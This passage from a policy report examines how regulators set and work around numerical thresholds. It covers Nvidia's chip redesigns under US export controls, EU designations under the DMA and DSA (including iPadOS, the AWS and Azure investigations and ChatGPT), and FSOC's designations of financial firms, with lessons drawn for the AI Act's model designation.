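- an interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second, the figure in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a law firm's summary

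The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its interconnect speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

By early November Nvidia had a replacement for Chinese customers, the A800, which kept the A100's full processing power but had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both its processing and interconnect thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by reducing either. A 4 percent cut in processing would have been enough for the A100, but the H100, with a processing performance of about 15,800, would have needed a 70 percent cut. Reducing the interconnect speed worked for both chips, and in 2023 Nvidia sold a version of the H100 with reduced interconnect speed as the H800.

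The slower links hindered training somewhat. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so chips with slow links spend more time waiting. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which were just within the US export limits, and used only a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold.

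### The 2023 revision

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau announced new limits. It had learned that chips outside the first rule could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. It dropped interconnect speed, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. The new limits use two measures:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

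Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The area used to calculate density includes only processor silicon made with modern transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding memory.

For chips sold for use in data centres, the rule created two groups:

| What the exporter to China needed | Total processing performance | Performance density |
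|---|---|---|
| A licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| A licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| To notify the Bureau | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| To notify the Bureau | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters could ship a chip in the notification group to China if the Bureau and other agencies raised no objection within 25 days. The government would at least learn of chips close to the limit, whereas the EU's AI Office cannot count on learning of models just below the compute threshold.

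The density limit stops a simple workaround, which is to divide a powerful chip into smaller ones and sell more of them. Half an A100 would have a total processing performance of 2,496, well below 4,800. But it would have half the area, so its density would still be about 6.0 and it would need a licence. A quarter of an A100, with a performance of 1,248, would not need a licence, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

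Administration officials said that the density limit would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. It does, but both chips were already above the 4,800 performance threshold, so they needed a licence as soon as the Bureau removed the interconnect condition. The density limit is aimed at designs that Nvidia had not yet tried.

| Chip | Interconnect speed (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
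|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence or notice |
| H200 | 900 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |

The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied to its most powerful chips immediately. That ended a period in which Chinese customers could have rushed to buy them.

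### How narrowly the H20 fits

Nvidia's next chips for China became public on 9 November 2023, 23 days after the Bureau announced the rule. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips, the most powerful being the H20. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the start of the H20's mass production in the second quarter of 2024.

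According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, the H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same total:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the nearest limit of 2,400. Its density of about 2.9 is 9 percent below the other relevant limit, 3.2. Both limits are for the notification requirement. Nvidia avoided the licence requirement by a wide margin, but if the H20 had been 2 percent faster, the company would have had to notify the Bureau before shipping it to China.

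Nvidia kept the H20's density down by using the large piece of silicon it had designed for the H100 and leaving much of it switched off. Wccftech reports that only 78 of the 144 processing blocks are active. The H20's performance of 2,368 divided by the density limit of 3.2 is 740, so the chip must be larger than 740 square millimetres to stay below the limit. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres. The unused part costs money to make, but it counts toward the area.

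Reusing an existing design probably explains much of Nvidia's speed. Chipmakers may also have had some idea of what was coming. The Bureau says it worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on revising the limits, and those committees include people from industry.

Neither limit covered memory. The H20 can read four terabytes from its memory each second, more than the standard H100. That matters because a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Patel and colleagues found the H20 over 20 percent faster than the H100 at this work, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance.

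The revised rule largely worked for training, because the H20 is much weaker than the H100. But reasoning models soon made inference a larger source of capability, and the H20 is strong at inference.

### "Is informed" letters

The Bureau did not need a new rule to stop sales of the H20. US export regulations allow it to tell a company that a particular item needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for a restricted purpose. The requirement begins when the company "is informed", so the notice is called an "is informed" letter. The Bureau can send one to a single company, with immediate effect, and does not have to publish it.

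In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it could still do AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia had already redesigned chips this way, and the H20 stayed on sale for the rest of her time in office.

The letter came on 9 April 2025, under President Trump. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the letter required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or a combination of the two. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use the regulations already restricted. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a policy group that argued this had probably happened, because China's Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train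 a large model.

The Bureau's letter made another redesign harder because it covered any chip with equivalent memory or links. If it had named only the H20, Nvidia could have changed the chip slightly and sold it under a new name. The letter was something between a designation and a revised threshold, though it applied only to the company that received it. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, also had to stop selling its MI308 chip, according to Fortune (2025). The phrase "combination thereof" is vague, which makes it harder for a company to comply but also harder to design a chip that falls just below the limit.

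Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected. It also forecast $8 billion in lost H20 sales for the following quarter. But Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the ten weeks before the letter, slightly more than the charge, and demand was still growing. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wanted the sales stopped, three Chinese firms had ordered over 1.3 million chips, worth more than $16 billion.

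### Licences in return for money

On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement remained, but in July the government began to issue licences. In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds.

This arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids the government from charging for licence applications. At the end of August, the government had still not put the 15 percent requirement into a regulation, according to remarks by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reported by Fortune. H20 sales were also low, at about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). By then, the Chinese government was discouraging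 firms from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went much further and agreed to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress points out that the H200's processing performance is almost ten times the control threshold, using the limit of 1,600 for dense chips. It is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800 that applies to chips of any density. By the measure in the export rules, the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the figure at 13 times, apparently because it counts a shortcut that lets the H200 skip zeros in its calculations, which the rules leave out.

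The government restricted the weaker chip in April and agreed to allow the far stronger H200 eight months later. It could do this by changing its licensing policy, without raising the technical limits. In 2023 the Bureau had combined those limits with a presumption that it would refuse licences for China. In January 2026 it began to consider H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions. Nvidia still needed a licence but now had a good chance of getting one.

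The government's share of the money rose to 25 percent. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a tariff on them. An import tariff is probably easier to defend in court than an export charge, although the purpose is the same.

### Approvals and deliveries in 2026

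The Bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in July that only a very small number had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

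The delay came partly from China, which requires its own import licences and grants them case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them. The government had issued new export rules the day before. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China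 AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia has also left these sales out of its forecast.

Two days later, The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people. He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. These agencies review applications so that no single department decides alone, and overriding them would remove one of the few checks on the Bureau.

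### Speed and reversibility

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First general limits | 7 October 2022 | |
| A800 becomes public | Early November 2022 | 1 month |
| Revised limits | 17 October 2023 | 11 months |
| H20 becomes public | 9 November 2023 | 23 days |
| Letter on the H20 | 9 April 2025 | 17 months |
| First H20 licences | July 2025 | 3 months |
| Trump agrees to H200 sales | December 2025 | 5 months |
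| Bureau eases H200 licensing | January 2026 | 1 month |

Nvidia took about a month to respond to each rule with a new chip, while the government took 11 and 17 months to respond to the chips. These figures make Nvidia look slightly faster than it was, because its engineers had started work before the products became public. The August 2022 letter gave them a six-week head start on the A800. Nvidia still had a long time to sell each design.

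The government took 17 months to send the H20 letter, the slowest response in the table, even though letters are the faster power. A letter takes little time to write, so most of those months went on deciding whether to send it. The Institute for Progress wants the government to plan further ahead and update its controls more quickly. That would help with general limits, which take time to work out technically, but the government already had both the information and the power to act on the H20.

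This record would encourage a company considering another redesign. The H20 earned Nvidia billions of dollars before the letter arrived, and the government softened its position three months later. If officials had acted in December 2023, as Raimondo's warning implied they would, Nvidia would have lost its investment before mass production began, and the next redesign would have looked much riskier.

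The reversals also made lobbying more useful to companies. Engineers can find a way around a published limit, but the company cannot negotiate it. Once a licence depends instead on an official's willingness to approve, lobbying that official or the president helps the company more than redesigning the chip. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the government eased its policy on the H200. He may have had good arguments, including that the controls would encourage Chinese firms to develop their own chips. But the government had justified the H20 letter by the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, and a payment of 15 percent does not reduce that risk.

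The Bureau did not have to show that it had a good reason to reverse its decision, such as evidence that officials had misjudged the danger or that Chinese chips had improved enough to make the restriction pointless. Reversal should still be possible, because a power that nobody can undo would be dangerous in careless hands. But the law requires the Bureau to keep most licensing information confidential. The public learned of the H20 letter because Nvidia had to tell its investors, and of the 879,000 approved chips because a congressional committee released the records. A private company might have received the same letter and licences without any outsider knowing.

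A simple reform would keep the speed of the letters and make them harder to trade away. A letter could take effect at once but expire after six months unless the Bureau published a general rule with the same content and explained its reasons. To relax the restriction later, the Bureau would then have to amend the rule publicly and explain why. It has moved that quickly once before, issuing the first general limits only six weeks after its August 2022 letter on the A100. The memory and interconnect test in the H20 letter does not appear to have become a general rule.

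## The EU's designation of platforms that miss the numerical tests

The European Commission had been designating online platforms for more than three years before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 aims to stop the largest platforms from shutting out rivals and exploiting the businesses that depend on them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of the same year requires online services to deal with illegal content and other harms. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for services above a certain number of users, but only the DMA lets the Commission designate a service below that number. The AI Act's procedure for designating models closely resembles the DMA's.

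### Numbers and judgement in the Digital Markets Act

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers". A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position. The law presumes all of this if the company passes two numerical tests:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, while offering the same service in at least three member states
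- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of the service in the EU, in each of the last three financial years

A company that passes both tests must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. At the end of 2025 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 regulated services between them, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

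Companies can rebut the presumption. In November 2025 Apple notified the Commission that its advertising service and Apple Maps had passed the tests, but argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed ten weeks later and designated neither. A company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is also the standard for AI developers above the compute threshold.

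The Commission can also open a market investigation into a service that does not meet the numerical tests. It considers the company's size, its number of users, how much the service gains from having many users, how hard it is for them to leave, and whether the company can use its other products to strengthen its position. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission "shall endeavour to conclude" the investigation within 12 months, which makes this a target rather than a deadline.

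Article 13 forbids a company to split a service by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means in order to stay under the thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so. It can also demand information from a company it suspects. The phrase "in order to" weakens the ban because it requires showing the company's purpose, and companies divide products for many reasons and seldom record that they did so to avoid a law.

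The Commission has relied more on deciding what counts as one service. Apple argued in 2023 that Safari was three browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version had enough users. The Commission treated the three as one browser and designated it. It treated the App Store the same way, and Apple has challenged that decision in court. This approach works better than proving a motive, since the Commission only has to show that the versions serve the same purpose. The AI Act has no clause like Article 13. If a developer replaced one large model with several specialised ones that each stayed below 10^25 operations, the Commission would have to argue that they were a single model or designate them individually.

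A company can also fall below the numerical thresholds by changing its service. Meta removed business users from Marketplace, its site for second-hand goods, and asked the Commission in March 2024 to lift the designation. The Commission lifted it in April 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. It did not examine Meta's other argument, that Marketplace was too small to be an important gateway.

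This is mostly a reasonable result, even though it looks like threshold gaming. The DMA protects businesses that depend on a platform, and there is much less to protect once they have left, although some of the sellers Meta removed may have lost a useful outlet. By contrast, a developer who distils a model to stay below the compute threshold removes nothing that the AI Act was meant to control. Regulators can usefully ask whether the change that lowered the number also lowered the risk.

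### iPadOS

Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, was the first service that the Commission designated despite its missing the numerical thresholds. On 5 September 2023 the Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system, Safari and the App Store. On the same day it opened an investigation into whether iPadOS was an important gateway, according to *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act*. It had accepted that iPadOS was separate from the iPhone's operating system, so it could not add their users together.

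The Commission found that iPadOS had roughly 110,000 business users, about eleven times the required number. It fell short only on end users, but their number was already close to the 45 million threshold and the Commission expected it to rise soon. According to the news report *EU Commission designates iPadOS as gatekeeper*, the Commission also concluded that Apple used its wider range of products to discourage people from switching to other tablets, and that app developers were tied to the iPad because its users were numerous and commercially attractive. It added that the iPad was especially important for some uses, such as games.

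The European Commission announced the designation on 29 April 2024, nearly eight months after opening the investigation. Apple then had six months to comply, so the duties took effect almost 14 months after the investigation began.

The iPadOS case was fairly easy because iPadOS narrowly missed one numerical threshold and the Commission already knew Apple's business well from the designations it had just made. Designating an AI model at a third of the compute threshold, from a company the AI Office had never dealt with, would take more work. The evidence would also go out of date faster, whereas people's reluctance to change tablets was unlikely to disappear during an eight-month investigation.

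### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

The investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure are harder cases because the numerical tests suit cloud computing badly. When the investigations opened, Newsday reported that designation depends partly on user numbers, which makes it harder to apply to cloud providers. A bank may run its app on AWS for millions of customers, but those customers have no account with Amazon. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a paper from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, proposes extending the analysis of end users to people who reach a cloud provider through other companies' services. The same difficulty would arise with an AI model that reaches the public mainly through other firms' products.

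The Commission opened both investigations on 18 November 2025, along with a third into whether the DMA's duties work for cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). The Dutch competition authority joined the investigating team. The AI Office could sensibly borrow staff from a national authority to make up for its own shortage.

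On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that its preliminary view was that it should designate them. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and have held leading positions for many years. Their capacity and investment appear to have grown much faster than their competitors'. Customers find it expensive to leave. The Commission added that customers increasingly choose a cloud provider for its AI tools and partnerships, and that AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems.

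Only a little of this reasoning depends on user numbers. The Commission replaced the user threshold with evidence about investment, market position and the cost of switching, all relevant to whether businesses can avoid the two companies. It could make a similar case for designating an AI model, using test results and performance on customers' tasks in place of the compute figure.

The companies could then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. In *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, Stan (2026) reports AWS's argument that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act and that further rules could deter investment. The objection has some force because the Data Act makes it easier to switch providers, but unlike the DMA, the Data Act does not stop a provider from favouring its own products.

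Stan, drawing on a Bloomberg report, wrote in October that the Commission planned to decide in November but might be late. The 12-month target passed on 18 November. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a later Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the Commission will designate both services. The Commission had not done so by 6 December. If it does, the companies will have six months to comply, and breaches can bring fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide sales, or 20 percent if repeated.

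### ChatGPT and the 45 million user threshold

The DSA's upper tier covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the EU's population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, the Commission must adopt a delegated act that resets the threshold to a tenth of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so an increase of some 22 million would trigger a change, raising the threshold only to about 47 million.

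That rule leaves almost no room for dispute, because it gives the Commission a duty to act, a defined trigger and a public statistic that no company can influence. A similar rule for compute would need an equally trustworthy measure of the AI frontier, which does not yet exist.

| | Digital Markets Act | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main number | 45 million end users and 10,000 business users, plus a test of company size | 45 million users | 10^25 operations |
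| Can the Commission designate below it? | Yes, after a market investigation | No | Yes, under Annex XIII |
| Who can change it? | Legislators | The Commission, to follow population | The Commission, to follow technology |
| When do the duties start after designation? | Six months | Four months | At once |

Services publish their own user figures every six months, and the Commission can use other information if it doubts them. Pornhub reported 33 million users in 2023, but the Commission concluded that it had more than 45 million, the threshold for designation, and designated it that December. If the Commission had found 44 million, it could not have designated the site, however much harm the site was causing.

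On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It also designated Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. All three had declared user numbers above the threshold. Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* reported that the first designations, in April 2023, covered 19 services.

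ChatGPT's figure was 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this counts only people who use its search function. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". The Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid that can answer questions itself or search the web, according to TechCentral.ie's *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*. A chatbot that answered only from its training would be hard to fit into that definition, even if it had more users and was just as capable of giving a teenager dangerous advice.

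A developer could in theory stay under the threshold by limiting when its chatbot searches. ChatGPT was too far above the threshold for that to help, and users would notice the worse answers. A smaller problem is that the developer decides which conversations count as searches, so the Commission needs to be able to check the logs.

The Commission acted slowly, given how clear the numbers were. The designation came roughly ten months after OpenAI reported about 120 million search users for the six months to September 2025. Some of the delay may have come from the legal question of what kind of service ChatGPT is, which user data could not settle.

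OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content on its service and the risks the service poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish regular reports.

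These duties concern the service, so they do not replace designation under the AI Act. Uuk summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, who notes that the DSA does not regulate how developers build or train models. She wants the Commission's DSA team and its AI Office to connect their risk assessments. For example, if an audit of ChatGPT found that a cheap new model performed as well as the leading ones, the AI Office would have reason to investigate it.

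### What companies have argued in court

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to lose a challenge to a DMA designation. TikTok had met the numerical tests, and ByteDance tried to rebut the resulting presumption by arguing that most of its market value came from its business in China, that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram, and that users could easily move between apps. In July 2024 the EU's General Court upheld the designation. It accepted that ByteDance bore the burden of proof and that the Commission could demand evidence strong enough to make it highly plausible that the presumption was wrong.

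The court also rejected ByteDance's arguments on the facts. It found that ByteDance's worldwide value showed it had the money to develop TikTok in Europe, wherever it earned that money. It also found that TikTok may once have been a challenger but had grown very fast and reached about half the size of Facebook. The judges found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but held that these did not affect the result, and rejected a complaint of unequal treatment. ByteDance's appeal was still pending when the Commission reported on its court cases in May 2026.

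The same approach would probably apply to a developer that exceeded 10^25 operations and wanted to leave the upper tier. It would help the Commission much less against a model below the threshold, because the developer would have no presumption to rebut. The Commission would need evidence that is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion, which is the standard the Court of Justice set in *Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission lost that merger case because its predictions went further than its evidence.

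Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed how the Commission had counted its users. Zalando had published a figure of more than 83 million under the DSA, but it sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sales make it an online platform. It estimated from the value of those sales that just over 30 million people used the platform part of its business. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all 83 million, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen outside sellers' goods.

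This gives companies a good reason to keep detailed records. An AI developer could similarly argue that only some of its registered users had access to its best model. If it had no logs to prove this, the Commission could rely on *Zalando* and count them all. A court is less certain to allow such an inference about a model's capability, which the Commission can test for itself.

Amazon challenged the DSA's threshold itself. It argued that online shops do not pose the systemic risks that social networks do, and that including them breached its freedom to run a business and the principle of equal treatment. The General Court rejected these arguments in November 2025. It held that legislators have wide discretion, that a marketplace with more than 45 million users can expose a large part of the population to illegal products, and that legislators could treat different kinds of very large platforms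 alike. A developer who challenged the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary would probably lose for similar reasons, even though the number is somewhat arbitrary.

Equal treatment may matter more when the Commission designates an individual model than it did in the case of Amazon, which was objecting to a general rule that legislators had written. If the Commission designated a Chinese model at 5 × 10^24 operations but not a French model with the same compute and similar test scores, it would have to explain the difference. It could start with one of them for lack of staff, but comparing all the similar models it knew of and publishing the method would be much safer.

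A regulator's method can be open to legal challenge. In September 2025 Meta and TikTok won a case over the fees that large platforms pay under the DSA toward their own supervision. The fees depended on user numbers, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the decisions that imposed the fees. The General Court annulled those decisions because the method was an essential part of the calculation and belonged in a delegated act. A developer could cite this ruling if the AI Office created a scoring formula for the criteria in Annex XIII and applied it mechanically. An overall judgement based on the criteria as written would be less open to this challenge.

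### Illumina and the limits of a borrowed power

The Commission's worst defeat over a numerical threshold came in merger law. Companies must notify the Commission of a merger if their turnover exceeds certain amounts. Large firms sometimes buy start-ups that could become important competitors but have too little turnover, if any, to require notification. Efficient AI models pose much the same problem for a compute threshold, because they can be capable and still fall below it.

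The Commission found what looked like a solution in Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, which lets member states refer mergers to the Commission. It had long discouraged referrals from states that had no power to review the merger themselves, but in 2021 it began to invite them. That year it began reviewing the American gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in the EU. The Commission prohibited the merger and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it without permission.

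In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the merger. The Court found that legislators had written Article 22 mainly for countries that had no merger control of their own, not to correct thresholds that turned out to be too high. It said companies needed to be able to tell in advance whether they had to notify a merger, and to whom. If important mergers fell below the thresholds, legislators could change the thresholds. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine. Some national legislatures have since taken the safer route of giving their own authorities an express power to call in small mergers.

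Legislators wrote the designation power into Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act to cover models below the threshold, so *Illumina* does not threaten the power itself. The case does suggest limits on how the Commission may use it. Suppose the Commission decided 10^25 was too high and designated every notable model above 5 × 10^24 after a brief look at each. A developer could argue that this was really a new threshold, adopted without the delegated act that Article 51(3) requires. A court would probably take that argument seriously, especially if the decisions all gave much the same reasons.

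The same reasoning would apply to stretching the other parts of the Act. If the Commission wanted to bring in a particular distilled model, it would have a stronger case for designating the model based on its capabilities than for reversing its position on the teacher model's compute to push the total over 10^25.

Even a developer that wins its case might gain little. The General Court decided ByteDance's case in about eight months under a fast-track procedure, but Zalando and Amazon each waited more than two years, by which time an AI model would probably be obsolete. The AI Act gives a designated developer no time to prepare, so the developer would probably ask a judge to suspend its duties as soon as it sued. ByteDance made such a request and lost. Amazon won a suspension of one duty, to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed it six months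 later. Judges require proof of serious harm that a later victory could not repair, and the cost of testing a model is unlikely to qualify. A developer might do better by objecting to handing over its model's weights, because a leak would be irreversible.

None of the designation lawsuits in the Commission's May 2026 report concerns iPadOS, so the EU courts have apparently yet to review a designation that rests on judgement instead of the numerical tests. If the Commission designates AWS and Azure and either company sues, the General Court will have to decide how much evidence such a designation needs. Its ruling would give the AI Office a much better idea of the evidence it needs to designate a model below the compute threshold.

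## US designation of financial firms as systemically important

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US financial regulators, use its judgement to place a financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. FSOC designated four companies for this supervision in 2013 and 2014. A judge struck down one of the designations in 2016, and FSOC had withdrawn the other three by October 2018. It has not designated a company since.

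### Why Congress created the power

Before the 2008 financial crisis, no federal agency supervised large investment banks and insurers as strictly as it did ordinary banks. Trouble at the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers and at the insurer AIG then made the crisis worse. Congress adopted what the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes as a compromise, rather than putting every financial company above a certain size under the Federal Reserve. Bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets came under stricter rules automatically, and FSOC would choose the other companies one at a time.

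Firms with the same amount of assets can pose different risks in different industries, which was a good reason to treat them differently. For example, a lender that has to renew its borrowing every few days can collapse much faster than a life insurer of the same size.

FSOC can designate a company if its financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". It must consider ten listed factors, such as the company's debts, its ties to other large financial firms and how closely other agencies already regulate it, as well as any other risk-related factor it finds appropriate. Like the criteria in the AI Act's Annex XIII, these factors have no weights.

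FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. A designation needs two-thirds of the votes, including the Secretary's. The company can ask for a hearing before the final vote, except in an emergency. If designated, it has 30 days to sue, and the court may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". FSOC must review each designation at least once a year and can withdraw it by the same two-thirds vote.

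The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) used numerical thresholds only to decide which companies to examine. Under its 2012 guidance, a company moved past the first stage to further review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. In the second stage, staff studied those companies using public data and other regulators' files. A company learned that it was under review only when it reached the third stage, an in-depth evaluation for which it could submit its own evidence.

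| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after the company shrank |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

### MetLife's lawsuit

FSOC told MetLife, a life insurer, in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage. Over the following 14 months, MetLife met FSOC staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC voted 9 to 1 to designate the company in December 2014, 17 months after the first notice.

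Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled MetLife's designation in March 2016. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), she found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance in two ways without admitting it. The guidance said that FSOC would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but FSOC assumed that MetLife would fall into distress and considered what would follow.

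The guidance also said that a threat existed only if the disruption to financial markets would be severe enough to significantly damage the economy. FSOC had instead added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife. It noted, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security and "could sustain losses", but it never estimated those losses or identified which investors would get into financial trouble. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral that would protect MetLife's creditors.

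Collyer held that either departure was enough to cancel the designation. She also ruled that FSOC should have considered what designation would cost MetLife, which the company put at billions of dollars. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided six months after FSOC's vote. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that MetLife would have to follow, so the costs were hard to estimate. The benefits were equally uncertain for the same reason, but FSOC had assumed them.

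Treasury Secretary Jack Lew objected that FSOC exists to deal with very unlikely events, and that the failure of AIG or Lehman would have seemed highly unlikely before the crisis. He was right about the law's purpose, but FSOC could have rewritten its guidance to say so before designating MetLife. A law professor quoted in American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council* thought FSOC could designate MetLife again with a fuller explanation, and that the ruling on cost would have much wider effects. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right.

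The AI Office would face a similar problem if it published a method for designating models and then departed from it, because EU courts also expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or justify the exception. The Office should still publish a method so that companies know what to expect. But the method would be much harder to follow if it committed the Office to estimating the harm a model could do rather than comparing test results. The AI Act makes the easier approach possible because the Commission can rely on equivalent capabilities and does not have to predict a disaster. An American law that copied FSOC's wording would require something closer to a prediction.

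### GE Capital's escape

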